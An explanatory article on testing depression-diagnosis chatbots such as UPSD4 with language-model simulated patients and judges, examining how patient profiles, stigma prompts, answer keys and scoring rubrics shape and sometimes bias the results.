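# Evaluating mental-health chatbots with simulated patients: discretion, empathy, coherence, fluency and diagnosis

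## The interviewing chatbot, the simulated patient and the judge

An interviewing chatbot for depression asks a person about mood, sleep, energy and similar topics to identify symptoms, then gives a diagnosis. Before real patients use such a chatbot, researchers often test it on simulated patients, which are language models instructed to play a person of a given age, history and severity of depression. After the conversation, another language model, the judge, scores it using a written rubric. The researchers also compare the chatbot's diagnosis with the one in the patient profile, the text that defined the simulated patient.

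*Breaking the Stigma! Unobtrusively Probe Symptoms in Depression Disorder Diagnosis Dialogue* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes UPSD4, a chatbot designed to ask about symptoms tactfully enough that people who are ashamed of depression will still answer. It is a convenient example of the method because its developers published their prompts, rubrics and results. Its models are old (the GPT-4 version dates from November 2023), so its scores help to explain the measurement but don't show what chatbots can do now.

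Cao and colleagues concluded that UPSD4's way of asking questions makes users more willing to express themselves. That may well be true of people, but the evidence comes from GPT-4 playing patients, and no real patient talked to UPSD4. Which claims about a chatbot can a test of this kind support, and what has to go right at each step for them to hold?

### What the interview has to establish

A psychiatric intake is a clinician's first structured conversation with a patient. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, it has to identify the main complaint, assess the risk of self-harm, characterise the symptoms and their severity, and determine what happens next. UPSD4 attempts the part about symptoms and severity, and only for depression. Its criteria come from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification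 of diseases. ICD-11 requires at least five symptoms for a depressive episode, as Härter and Schneider explain in *Affective disorders* (2025), and at least one of the five must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. UPSD4 keeps a list of nine symptoms, which Cao and colleagues call slots:

| Symptom | What the chatbot must find out |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Lasting sadness, hopelessness, desperation or a sense of meaninglessness |
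| Loss of interest | Little interest in anything, most of the day and almost every day |
| Decreased energy | Fatigue that makes even simple tasks hard to finish |
| Self-loathing | Strong guilt, self-blame or worthlessness |
| Suicidal tendency | Thoughts of self-harm or suicide |
| Poor concentration | Trouble with attention, memory or decisions |
| Disrupted sleep | Much less sleep, much more, or frequent waking |
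| Changed appetite or weight | Eating too much or too little, or a large change in weight |
| Psychomotor change | Slowed movement and thinking, or restlessness |

These nine symptoms match the list in DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, as reproduced in *Introducing a depression-like syndrome for translational neuropsychiatry*. ICD-11 adds a tenth, hopelessness, which UPSD4 counts as part of depressed mood. *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok* lists it separately in its ICD-11 coding scheme. Someone who is both sad and hopeless therefore has one symptom on UPSD4's list and two on ICD-11's, which could decide the diagnosis for a patient near the threshold of five symptoms.

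The chatbot also has to place the patient in one of four severity classes: none, mild, moderate or severe. Härter and Schneider write that severity under ICD-11 depends on the number of symptoms, their intensity and how far they impair the person's life. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* leaves out the number of symptoms. On either reading, two people with the same six symptoms can belong in different classes, so the interviewer has to ask how bad the symptoms are as well as whether they are present. A human interviewer would also want to know whether grief or another disorder explains the symptoms better, but UPSD4 has no slot for that.

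### Why people hold back

All of this depends on the patient's answers, and many patients withhold information. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, surveyed 4,510 US adults online in two samples, one limited to people aged 50 and over. Of those who had been depressed, 38.1% in the general sample and 29.0% in the older one had at some point avoided telling a clinician. The figures for suicidal thoughts were 37.8% and 37.0%. Embarrassment was the most common reason, given for about seven in ten of the things withheld, followed by not wanting to be lectured or judged. The samples do not represent the whole US population, and the questions concerned human clinicians, so the survey does not measure how much people would hide from a chatbot.

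Researchers discuss this reluctance under the heading of stigma, and they distinguish kinds of stigma by whose attitude is at issue.

Public stigma is the general population's belief in stereotypes about people with depression, and the discrimination that follows. It gives people a practical reason to stay silent, since others may treat them worse after learning of a diagnosis. *Barriers and facilitators of help-seeking among unemployed persons with mental health problems* describes people who avoid treatment so that they won't be labelled. A 25-year-old woman in *Effects of mental health stigma on loneliness, social isolation, and relationships* hid her antidepressants so that nobody would ask what was wrong.

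Personal stigma is what someone believes about depressed people in general, such as that they are weak or could snap out of it. It can keep people from disclosing depression even when they are not trying to hide it. *Doctor, my back hurts and I cannot sleep* summarises work by Schomerus and colleagues, who found that people who blamed the mentally ill, or approved of discriminating against them, were less likely to recognise a mental health problem in themselves. Such a person may sincerely deny being depressed but still answer a question about sleep accurately.

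Self-stigma arises when people turn those beliefs on themselves. *The general impact of self-stigma of mental illness on adult patients* describes it as shame, embarrassment and low self-esteem over having the problem. A person with self-stigma may know what is wrong and find it painful to say so. One 22-year-old man in the study of loneliness told people that he was just having a bad day, because he would rather not acknowledge the real reason.

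Papers label types of stigma differently, so a label alone may not show what a study measured. Griffiths, Christensen and Jorm (2008) note in *Predictors of depression stigma* that their "personal stigma" is what Patrick Corrigan's group calls "public stigma". The Griffiths questionnaire has nine statements about the respondent's own views and nine parallel ones about the views of "most people". Men scored higher than women on the first nine but not on the second, which is some evidence that the two halves measure different things. The nine statements Cao and colleagues used to check their simulated patients match the personal half. Only one, about telling nobody, concerns what the respondent would do if depressed.

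### From actors to language models

Medical schools faced a similar problem long before chatbots, because untried interviewers need practice and sick people should not have to provide it. According to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, Howard Barrows, a medical educator at the University of Southern California, introduced what he called "programmed patients" in 1963. These were people who had learned to present a particular patient's complaints and manner, and they are now usually called standardised patients. *Simulated patients in medical education* lists among their advantages that they are available when a school needs them, can repeat a case, and make difficult scenarios ethically acceptable.

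A script also sets the information a patient can reveal, so an examiner can measure how much of it an interviewer draws out. In studies with standardised patients that Shi and colleagues cite, physicians drew out only about 55% of the information that experts considered important. Disclosure correlated more strongly with open-ended questions (0.72) than with closed ones (0.37).

Actors are expensive, though, and their performance varies between encounters. Language models remove most of the expense. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) brought 16 patient simulators into one software framework and compared several of them. Those that ran on a commercial model cost $0.05 to $0.15 a session. Safety matters more than cost, because a chatbot that fails with a real user may give harmful advice to someone who is already unwell. Cao and colleagues say they used simulators because of ethical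 concerns about involving real patients.

Simulated patients also make interviews repeatable. Clinicians rarely interview the same real patient independently, so it is hard to tell from old transcripts which interviewer is better. Shi and colleagues gave the same two simulated patients to six clinicians and to ten runs of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot recovered 88.0% of the scored facts and the clinicians 38.9%. But the chatbot also more often gave definite answers on topics that nobody had raised (56.8% against 27.8%), and it less often explored a safety concern that it had noticed (33.3% against 66.7%). The difference in facts recovered probably overstates the chatbot's advantage, because the clinicians had about 20 minutes, whereas intakes at their hospital routinely take over an hour. The clinicians also filled in the answer form from memory, while GPT-4o filled it in for the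 chatbot from the transcript.

In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, an early study with both kinds of chatbot, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a doctor chatbot and a patient chatbot on ChatGPT. Each chatbot talked only with humans. Psychiatrists who tried the first patient chatbot found it too calm, polite and cooperative. Chen and colleagues then added instructions for vague everyday language, mood swings and resistance to the doctor. Eleven other psychiatrists interviewed both versions and rated the new one somewhat more realistic, at 2.21 against 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 4. The new version also reported more symptoms that were not in its profile, with the share rising from 15.07% to 18.38%.

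Fourteen volunteers, spread evenly from no depression to severe depression, talked to four versions of the doctor chatbot. They gave the best marks for fluency, empathy and expertise to the version without a list of topics to cover, although it asked about only 38.10% of the topics a diagnosis requires. The version without instructions on empathy covered 66.07%, and the volunteers found it the most engaging. With 14 people these figures are rough, but they show that a chatbot can make a good impression on the person it interviews while skipping most of the required topics. Ratings of the conversation therefore cannot replace a measure of what the chatbot found out.

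Researchers now commonly use language models as both the interviewer and the patient. *PsyInterviewee* (2026) lists several patient simulators for testing interviewing systems. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Terra for its simulated patients, a far more capable model than any in the UPSD4 test.

### One UPSD4 test from start to finish

The test begins with a profile from D4, a Chinese dataset of depression-diagnosis dialogues that Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The profile gives the patient's age, gender, marital status and occupation, a summary of their condition, and one of the four severity labels. Cao and colleagues used GPT-4 to play two simulated patients from each profile. The non-stigma patient is given only the profile, while the with-stigma patient is also told to hold negative beliefs about depression and to be secretive, or refuse to answer,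 when a question might bring shame.

The chatbot then starts the interview. UPSD4's two modules both run on every turn. The conversational diagnosis module reads the conversation so far, updates the nine symptom slots and chooses the symptom to ask about next. The unobtrusive probing module decides how to ask. It first picks a broad approach (a probing question, an empathetic reply or a change of topic) and then one of nine specific strategies. One strategy is to mention what other people go through and ask what the patient thinks. Another is to use a word from the patient's last answer to lead into the next topic. The choice has two stages because language models choose badly from long lists. Finally, the module writes a short, colloquial message, under instructions to sound like a friend and to avoid talking directly about depression.

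In an example from Cao and colleagues, plain GPT-4 asked a with-stigma patient outright about thoughts of self-harm or suicide, and the patient declined to discuss it. UPSD4 asked more gently whether things had ever felt a bit too much, or whether the patient had even thought about giving up. The patient answered that it was overwhelming, sometimes to the point of wanting to give up. This answer may not settle the matter, because "giving up" need not mean suicide and a clinician would have to ask again.

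A slot becomes true if the patient has the symptom and false if not, with a reason of at most ten words. It stays open if the topic has not come up, the patient refuses to discuss it, or the model is unsure. A filled slot cannot change, so an early misreading stays in the record. The conversation ends when the diagnosis is complete or after 20 turns, which leaves a little over two turns per symptom.

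GPT-4 makes a diagnosis only when all nine slots are full. It assigns a severity class, which the researchers check against the label in the profile. The diagnosis rate is the share of conversations that reached a diagnosis, and accuracy is the share of all patients whose class the system named correctly.

Finally, GPT-4 judges the conversation, giving four scores from 1 to 5. Discretion (which the paper calls "discreetness") is how tactfully the chatbot gathers sensitive information. Empathy is how far its replies show understanding and give support. Coherence is how naturally the conversation moves between topics, and fluency is how natural each message is. GPT-4 also plays the patient and makes the diagnosis, and in the main version of UPSD4 it conducts the interview too.

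### The systems UPSD4 was up against

For comparison, Cao and colleagues ran the same test on four other systems. CPT is an older Chinese language model that they trained on D4. EmoLLM is a small open model (8 billion parameters) tuned for mental-health conversations. The other two are general-purpose models, Qwen2 and GPT-4, which were instructed to conduct the interview but lacked UPSD4's modules. Cao and colleagues also built a version of UPSD4 on each of these two models, so that each version could be compared with the same model without the modules. The same GPT-4 procedure filled the slots and assigned severity for every system's conversations, so a difference in diagnosis should come from the conversation.

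The turn limit may affect some of the chatbots more than others. One of the four doctor chatbots in the study by Chen and colleagues was also CPT trained on D4, and its conversations with volunteers averaged about 41 turns, compared with 23 to 26 for the ChatGPT versions. If the two papers count turns in the same way, a limit of 20 stops CPT about halfway through its usual interview.

The most informative comparator is a reduced UPSD4 that is told to ask unobtrusively but not how. Like the full system, it receives the next symptom to ask about and has to sound like a friend, but it has no strategies to choose from. A gap between the full system and plain GPT-4 could come from the choice of topic, the friendly tone or the strategies, whereas a gap between the full and reduced versions points much more directly to the strategies, at least for patients played by GPT-4.

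## Writing the simulated patient

Every chatbot in the UPSD4 test interviewed the same simulated patients, so how Cao and colleagues wrote them affects all the scores. The writer of a simulated patient must decide where its profile comes from, how much the patient may reveal in one reply, what it must deny, and how to turn the profile into the answer key for the diagnosis.

### Where UPSD4's patients come from

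The profiles come from the D4 dataset, which Yao, Shi and colleagues (2022) built without medical records, which are confidential. They used a simple chatbot in WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, to ask volunteers fixed questions about mood, interest, sleep, appetite, daily functioning and suicidal thoughts. The volunteers' short answers, such as yes or no or an estimate of severity, produced 478 self-reported "portraits". Of these, 68 came from people who said a clinic had diagnosed them with depression, and 53 of those people were in a depressive episode at the time.

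Yao and colleagues estimated from questionnaire answers alone that 214 of the portraits showed some degree of depression. At least 146 of the 214 must have come from people who reported no clinical diagnosis, though some of them may well have had undiagnosed depression.

Crowd workers then acted out consultations, with 127 playing patients and 74 playing doctors. Most of the patient actors did not have depression. To prepare them, Yao and colleagues explained the symptoms, gave them some real patients' self-reports, and asked them to imagine events in the life of the person described in the portrait. The workers playing doctors had a list of 41 items to ask about. Of 4,428 conversations, 1,339 (30%) passed quality control. Yao and colleagues removed those that were unfinished, too short or poorly rated, and psychiatrists and psychotherapists rejected others as below clinical standard.

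The professionals also judged severity. They read the portrait and the transcript, assigned a severity class and wrote a short summary of the symptoms.

The symptoms recorded for a case can change a lot between the patient's own report and the clinician's summary, as a published example from D4 shows. A 21-year-old student had reported loss of interest, poor concentration, fatigue, low self-worth, restlessness and slowing, and trouble functioning in his studies and relationships. An actor then played him, and the clinician's summary added depressed mood, left out the restlessness and slowing, and described his social functioning as relatively good. The clinician rated his depression as moderate and recommended a specialist hospital for a firm diagnosis.

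The mix of severity classes changed too. By the first estimate, about 10% of the portraits were mild cases, but 26% of the final conversations are labelled mild. Yao and colleagues do not say whether this is because the actors used the mild portraits more often or because the clinicians reclassified some cases.

Cao and colleagues used only the profiles and the severity labels, not the acted conversations. But each of their profiles includes a "summary", which is probably the clinician's, since D4's portraits contain only a list of symptoms and some demographic details. If so, GPT-4 plays the patient from a clinician's summary of an actor's performance, which was itself based on another person's answers to a questionnaire.

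In *Depression Diagnosis Dialogue Simulation*, Lan, Jin and colleagues (2024) also tested a chatbot on D4, but they overstate the label by treating it as a professional psychiatrist's real-life verdict. A psychiatrist normally diagnoses a person after talking to them, whereas D4's professionals judged transcripts of one actor interviewing another. Even Yao and colleagues warn that the dataset cannot reproduce how actual patients and doctors express themselves.

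Two chatbots can still be compared despite this, because both face the same patients and the same labels. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. UPSD4's best result with non-stigma patients was 53.79%, which is 71 of 132. D4's test set has 132 cases according to Lan and colleagues, so Cao and colleagues probably used those patients. UPSD4 therefore agreed with a clinician's reading of a performance in 71 cases, which doesn't show how often it would agree with a psychiatrist who had met the patient.

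### What the non-stigma patient may say

Cao and colleagues published the full instructions for their non-stigma patient. Most of the instructions make the patient easier to score, but each also removes something real people do.

UPSD4's simulated patient can express only one symptom per reply. Real people often mention several at once, for instance that they sleep badly, feel exhausted and can't concentrate at work. Open questions are useful partly because they invite answers like this. With UPSD4's patient, a chatbot gains little from an open question and may do just as well by working down a list of symptoms.

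The patient must explicitly deny any symptom that is not in its summary. Real people also say they aren't sure, they hadn't noticed, or it depends on the day. The rule also turns omissions from the summary into denials. If GPT-4 played D4's student from the clinician's summary, it would have to deny the restlessness that the student reported, because the summary omits it. Firm denials make the symptom slots easy to fill, which probably helps explain why every system except CPT, the older Chinese model, reached a diagnosis with all of its non-stigma patients.

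The non-stigma patient must neither exaggerate nor hide a symptom. People who feel no particular shame about depression may still play down their symptoms, forget when they began, or contradict themselves. The simulated patient is therefore closer to an ideal source of information than to an ordinary person without stigma, and results with it are best read as what a chatbot can achieve when the patient cooperates fully.

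Two instructions could have the opposite effect, since they allow the patient to be vague about a sensitive topic and to show anger or other swings of emotion. But they don't require either behavior, so GPT-4 could follow the prompt without ever showing them.

The prompt also asks for short, colloquial replies in a tone that suits the patient's age, gender, marital status and occupation. It supplies no life story beyond what the summary contains. Lan and colleagues found this to be a problem with their own D4 patients, who at first had only a list of symptoms and did little more than confirm or deny each one, so they had GPT-4 write life events for each patient from the acted conversation. Cao and colleagues left those conversations out, so their patients have to improvise any life events missing from the summary.

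### How the profile becomes the answer key

UPSD4's answer key contains only each patient's severity class. Cao and colleagues did not score the nine symptom slots against the profile, so a chatbot could get some symptoms wrong and still name the right class.

The patient model's prompt also includes the whole profile, with a "diagnosis risk" field that appears to be the severity label. A model told that it is playing a severe case may act more severely than its symptoms justify, which would make the class easier to guess. Lan and colleagues kept the label from their patients. A simple check is to run the same patients with and without the label and see whether accuracy falls when it is removed.

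Testers can also check whether the profile contains enough information to determine the label, since an interviewer can't draw out what the patient was never given. Yao and colleagues trained several small language models to predict severity from the clinicians' summaries. The best reached an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.92 for telling depressed from non-depressed cases, but only 0.72 for all four classes. The summaries for moderate and severe cases listed the same number of symptoms on average, so counting symptoms could not separate them. A current model might do better than those of 2022. Testers can find out by giving the diagnosing model the summary directly, with no interview, and can treat its accuracy as a rough upper limit on how accurate it could be after an interview.

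Information can also get lost in the conversation. Without its memory of earlier cases, the chatbot that Lan and colleagues built named the right depression class for 28.0% of the test cases when it read the original acted conversations, and for 16.4% when it interviewed simulated versions of the patients. Random guessing among the four classes would average 25%. The simulated patients may have expressed their symptoms less clearly than the actors did. But the interviewer also changed, from a trained crowd worker to a chatbot, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

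### PSYCHE: generating the patient and the key together

*PSYCHE* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses invented patients, so it does not need to derive a diagnostic label from a questionnaire. The tester chooses a disorder, an age and a sex. GPT-4o then fills in a profile much like a psychiatrist's notes, with the main complaint, the symptoms and their duration, triggers, family history and suicide risk. It writes a life history from the profile, then uses both to describe the patient's behaviour. This description covers things an interviewer would mostly observe, such as mood, amount of speech and insight into the illness. This order helps keep the behaviour consistent with the history. GPT-4o then plays the patient with all three texts in its prompt.

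Much of the same material also serves as the answer key. After the interview, Lee and colleagues ask the chatbot about one item at a time ("What is the patient's mood?") and compare each answer with what GPT-4o had written. Each item *i* has a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1 and a weight *wᵢ*, and the total is the sum of *wᵢsᵢ*. The weight is 5 for risks of suicide, self-harm and violence, 2 for observed behaviour, and 1 for facts the patient reports. For the level of suicidal ideation, a correct answer earns 1, an answer one level too high earns 0.5, and any underestimate earns 0. A chatbot that rates a high risk as moderate therefore loses five points, while one that misses what triggered the illness loses at most one.

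A developer can learn much more from this than from a single severity label, because the item scores show which parts of the interview went wrong. But the key is weaker for depression. GPT-4o tended to invent patients at low or moderate risk, so Lee and colleagues gave every patient with depression the same values: high suicidal ideation, a plan, a past attempt, a high risk of self-harm and a low risk of homicide. Under the published weights, these five items are worth nearly half of the available points. A chatbot could get all of those points without asking about suicide, by assuming that every depressed patient is in danger. Varying the values from patient to patient would reveal a chatbot that does this.

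Early prototypes of the patient recited their symptoms in tidy order, used technical terms from the profile and remained very cooperative even when the profile described them as uncooperative, so UPSD4's mild permission to be angry may have had little effect. The prototypes also talked at length when the profile called for little speech. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by specifying a length of about one to three words per reply.

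To check the result, ten psychiatrists who had not helped to develop PSYCHE each interviewed seven simulated patients, one for each disorder. They then saw what the profile specified for 24 items and judged whether the patient had portrayed each one appropriately. Lee and colleagues call the share of psychiatrists who approved an item its conformity score. The mean score was 93%, and for depression it was 97%. This is good evidence that the patients did not plainly contradict their profiles, but weaker evidence that an interviewer could have worked out the values unaided, because the psychiatrists knew the intended answers when they judged.

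Some items failed badly despite the high average:

| Disorder | What the profile specified | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | High risk of homicide | 0% |
| Bipolar disorder | Circumstantial speech, which wanders through needless detail | 40% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Intellectual insight, meaning that the person recognises the illness but does not change | 50% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | True emotional insight, which does lead to change | 50% |

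Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's safety policies kept it from expressing a risk of homicide. If so, a chatbot that asked about violence properly would get a misleading answer and lose points for reporting it. The simulated patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder said it had thought it was just a little fussy about cleanliness. Conflicting instructions probably caused this, since the prompt also told the patient to respond as a typical patient would.

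PSYCHE's total score correlated strongly with a psychiatrist's scores (r = 0.85), but in only 20 evaluations. Four chatbots (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with a basic and a guided prompt) interviewed the same depression patient five times each. The psychiatrist, a co-author, did all the expert scoring, using a rubric and weights close to PSYCHE's. Chatbots with the guided prompt, which listed the items to cover, consistently scored higher, and a gap between two such groups can produce much of a correlation by itself. The correlation also depended on the weights, falling to 0.78 when the risk items counted most and behaviour least, and rising to 0.94 when the emphasis was nearly the reverse. The total score's correlation with the same psychiatrist's ratings on a separate scale of interview quality was 0.64. The score can probably distinguish a well-instructed interviewer from a poorly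 instructed one when the patient has depression, but the 20 evaluations don't show whether it can rank two good interviewers or works for the other six disorders.

### TalkDep: writing patients to a questionnaire total

In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) first set the severity of each of their 12 personas as a total on the BDI-II, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. The totals run from 5 for Noah to 40 for Maria, with three personas in each of four severity levels. Three clinical psychologists helped design the persona template, which also includes a personal history, a style of speech and up to four key symptoms.

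Presetting a persona's total doesn't guarantee that it will sound that depressed, so Wang and colleagues added a check. One model writes five sample conversations for the persona, and another reads them as if they were recorded therapy sessions and estimates the total. If the estimate is within five points of the target, the samples become part of the persona's prompt. If not, the first model tries again. This tolerance is fairly wide. Ethan's total is 12, but he would pass with conversations that read like an 8, which is closer to the 7 assigned to Priya, who is in the level below.

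The key symptoms also account for only part of the severity. Each of the BDI-II's 21 items scores from 0 to 3, so four symptoms can contribute at most 12 of Maria's 40 points. The language model has to fill in most of the rest. A tester can therefore check whether a chatbot rates Maria's depression as more severe than Ethan's, but knows the correct answers for only a few of her symptoms.

Two other clinical psychologists talked to all 12 personas and rated them on seven qualities, with an overall mean of 3.92 out of 5. Fluency averaged about 4.4 and humanness about 3.6, so the personas wrote well but seemed somewhat less human. Those with severe depression scored lower on engagement and information processing. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of realism, since severely depressed people engage less and think more slowly. But if the psychologists were rating how realistic the engagement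 was, a low score would be a criticism of the simulation. Rating forms need to state whether a low score describes the patient's symptoms or a flaw in the simulation.

Wang and colleagues also had four language models read pairs of transcripts and pick the more depressed persona. The best model was right in 86% of the 66 pairs. Several mistakes involved Marco, whose total of 38 puts him in the severe group but whose conversations sometimes seemed less severe than those of moderate personas. Comparisons like this are an easy way to find personas whose speech doesn't match their profile.

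### MentalHospital: building patients from health records

*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,193 de-identified psychiatric records from six medical centres, covering 76 disorders. Two psychiatrists reviewed each record to confirm that it was complete and that the diagnosis fitted ICD-11. Because each diagnosis comes from a real patient's care, it is a much more reliable answer key than D4's label.

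Yang and colleagues divided each record into three parts. The simulated patient receives the complaint, the history and the observations of the person's mental state. A separate module holds the test results and releases each one only if the chatbot orders that test. The diagnosis and treatment are hidden from the chatbot and serve as the reference. With this division, the simulated patient cannot recite its own laboratory results, and the chatbot has to decide which tests it needs.

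MentalHospital limits what the patient discloses by topic, whereas UPSD4 limits it to one symptom per reply. The patient's history is stored as separate memories. When the interviewer asks a question, the system either keeps the current memory or switches to another, and the patient answers only from the active one. A further step adds the patient's manner of speaking and behaving.

A test of these components shows that a model needs more than a real record to play a realistic patient. Given only the record, the model averaged 2.12 out of 5 for realism, and its hallucination rate (details that the record does not support) was 7.80%. Adding the person's manner raised realism to 4.12 but also raised the hallucination rate to 9.04%. Chen and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they made their patient chatbot less polite. Adding the topic memories as well lowered the hallucination rate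 to 3.08%, with realism at 4.17.

Yang and colleagues also had psychiatrists and psychology experts interview the simulated patients. They recovered 82.35% of the reference facts, compared with 69.06% for GPT-5.5, the best language model at this stage. Any test of this kind would benefit from such a comparison, because if skilled clinicians can't get the facts from a simulated patient, a chatbot's low score may be due to a flaw in the simulation.

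Records have their own gaps. Yang and colleagues excluded incomplete and ambiguous cases, so their simulated patients are clearer than many patients seen in clinics. They also rewrote sensitive events to protect privacy. More importantly for a test about shame, a record contains only what the patient disclosed or the clinician noticed. If someone hid suicidal thoughts from the hospital, the simulated patient based on their record won't have them.

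### Matching the profiles to the test

D4's profiles are good for comparing chatbots that screen for depression. About a third of its conversations involve people the clinicians judged not to be depressed, so a tester can measure how often a chatbot wrongly finds depression. A tester can't do this with PSYCHE, because each of its patients has one of seven disorders. PSYCHE is better for showing what an interviewer missed, and it can supply new patients of any age and either sex.

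TalkDep suits questions about degree, such as whether a chatbot recognises that one person is more depressed than another. But it has only 12 personas, so a single mistake changes accuracy by more than eight percentage points. MentalHospital is the best choice for testing whether a chatbot can tell disorders apart, especially as 308 of its cases have more than one diagnosis. Like PSYCHE, it can't be used to measure false alarms in healthy people, because all its cases are psychiatric patients.

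None of these profiles is sufficient to test UPSD4's central claim, that people who are ashamed reveal more when questions are tactful. The profiles list a person's problems but not which of them the person would refuse to discuss, or with whom, so a tester has to write that reluctance separately.

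## Adding stigma to the simulated patient

To test whether tactful questions help people who are ashamed of depression, Cao and colleagues simulated patients who felt this shame. They did so entirely through the prompt, which gave GPT-4 some negative ideas about depression and instructions on when to hold back.

### Ten profiles and an order to hold back

The negative ideas come from ten short texts, which Cao and colleagues call stigma profiles. These cover employment, income, career opportunities, health insurance, family, friendship, social interaction, isolation, self-esteem and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities). Each contains a stereotype about people with depression, a prejudice and a form of discrimination. In the employment profile, the stereotype is that people with depression can't handle stress at work. The prejudice is the patient's own worry that they aren't competent,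 and the discrimination is that employers might refuse to hire them.

Most of the profiles describe what other people think or do. Friends leave the person out, families doubt the person's abilities, and insurers charge more. These are good reasons to hide a diagnosis at work or at home, but less obviously reasons to hide poor sleep from a psychologist. The self-esteem profile is closer to self-stigma, since it mentions internalising negative views. No profile mentions suicide, sleep or appetite, so GPT-4 has to infer which questions the patient would find shaming.

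According to the prompt, the patient strongly agrees with these ideas. It should admit a problem listed in its summary if doing so could not cause stigma. If it thinks the psychologist's message will cause stigma, it is told both to be secretive and to refuse to answer, but the prompt doesn't explain when to do which.

### The prompt also changes the illness

If the two kinds of patient differed only in stigma, any difference in the results would be due to stigma. But Cao and colleagues changed several other instructions too:

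| | Non-stigma patient | With-stigma patient |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about depression | None supplied | Strongly agrees with the stigma profile |
| Severity | As the summary describes it | "Severe states", whatever the patient's label |
| Symptoms in the summary | Must not hide them | Admits them only if this could not cause stigma |
| Symptoms missing from the summary | Must explicitly deny them | May admit related ones, with no order to deny the rest |

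The instruction about severity applies even to patients labelled as having mild depression or none. Suppose a profile describes someone who is not depressed but has slept badly before an exam. Because the prompt describes this person's state as severe, GPT-4 may report weeks of exhaustion. A chatbot that records this accurately will probably diagnose depression, which will be scored as wrong because it doesn't match the patient's label.

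The patient may also admit a severe problem that is related to its summary but not in it. The profile's risk level determines which of four phrases, from "low likely" to "highly likely", describes how readily the patient does this. This should make invented symptoms rarer in healthy patients, but Cao and colleagues don't report checking whether GPT-4 invented symptoms at different rates for different phrases. If it did, the severity label also affects the patient's behaviour in this way.

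The with-stigma patient isn't told to deny symptoms it doesn't have, so it may be evasive about those too, leaving it unclear whether it has them. Some of the fall in the diagnosis rate between the two kinds of patient could therefore come from the missing instruction rather than shame.

### The questionnaire check

Cao and colleagues checked their simulated patients by having them rate nine statements, such as "Depression is a sign of personal weakness", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Totals can run from 9 to 45. Patients with stigma averaged 31.29, and those without it averaged 11.80.

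The gap is large, but the prompt made it easy to produce. It tells the patient to agree with negative ideas about depression and to make a clear choice whenever the psychologist mentions a "Five-point Likert scale" (a set of answers graded from disagreement to agreement). Every question in the check begins with that phrase and ends with a promise of confidentiality, so a patient told to be secretive has an exception for the questionnaire. The totals show that GPT-4 followed its instructions, but they are not evidence that it behaves in conversation as an ashamed person would.

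The patient agreed most strongly, at 4.93, that it would tell nobody if it had depression, which nearly repeats the instruction to be secretive. Its agreement that people with depression are dangerous rose only slightly, from 1.20 without stigma to 1.45 with it. This combination is odd compared with human answers. In *Psychometric Properties of the Dutch Depression Stigma Scale*, Boerema, van Zoonen and colleagues (2016) gave the same statements to 264 Dutch adults with signs of psychological distress. Those who saw depression as a weakness or not a real illness also tended to see depressed people as dangerous or unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two groups of statements. GPT-4 may call depression a weakness more readily than it calls depressed people dangerous.

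Cao and colleagues credit the questionnaire to Roeloffs and colleagues' 2003 study of stigma among primary-care patients, but its name and the order of its statements also match the Depression Stigma Scale, the Australian questionnaire that Griffiths and colleagues used. Someone who has never thought of themselves as depressed can score high on the personal half without feeling any shame.

Contempt for depression also does not reliably predict secrecy. In all three surveys that Griffiths and colleagues analysed, the statement about telling nobody was one of the two most weakly related to the rest of the personal stigma scale. Some people look down on depression but would talk about their own, and others hide theirs without thinking badly of anyone else. UPSD4's prompt combines the belief with the secrecy, so tests with its simulated patients cannot separate their effects.

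UPSD4's test compares patients who have far more stigma than most people to patients who have almost none. Boerema and colleagues scored each statement from 0 to 4, which lowers every total by nine. On their scale, UPSD4's patients average 22.3 with stigma and 2.8 without. The distressed Dutch adults averaged 13, and a separate group of 253 adults, recruited by students from their friends, family and neighbours, averaged 12. Both averages are about halfway between those of the two simulated groups.

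### Why indirect questions win

The with-stigma patient holds back when a question seems likely to cause stigma. UPSD4 is instructed to avoid talking directly about depression. A chatbot is likely to get a refusal if it asks bluntly about suicide, but an answer if it only hints at the subject. Refusals prevent a diagnosis by leaving it unclear which symptoms the patient has.

Cao and colleagues take UPSD4's higher diagnosis rate as a sign of greater willingness to talk, but they had already written this willingness into the patient's instructions. The argument is circular because they assume that people who are ashamed open up to indirect questions, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Finding out how people respond to sensitive questions requires studying real people.

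UPSD4 could still have failed the test. Its hints could have produced answers too vague to settle a symptom, or it could have run out of turns. The test shows that UPSD4 can be gentle enough to meet GPT-4's standard of tact and still collect usable answers, and that some chatbots do this better than others. But it could not have shown that patients prefer plain questions, because the prompt describes no patient who does.

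Some newer simulators build in the same reward more explicitly. Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, give each patient a level of trust that rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when the clinician is neutral and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The language model that writes the patient's replies receives a hidden fact only after trust has passed a threshold and the conversation has met a condition attached to that fact.

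This is an improvement in one way, because the model cannot reveal a secret it has not been given, whereas UPSD4's patient has its whole summary in the prompt from the start. Testers can also read the rule and change it. Mohta and colleagues built the design to train psychiatrists, and it makes sense for that purpose because the rule reflects what the teachers want to encourage. But using it as evidence that consideration makes patients talk would be as circular as UPSD4's test.

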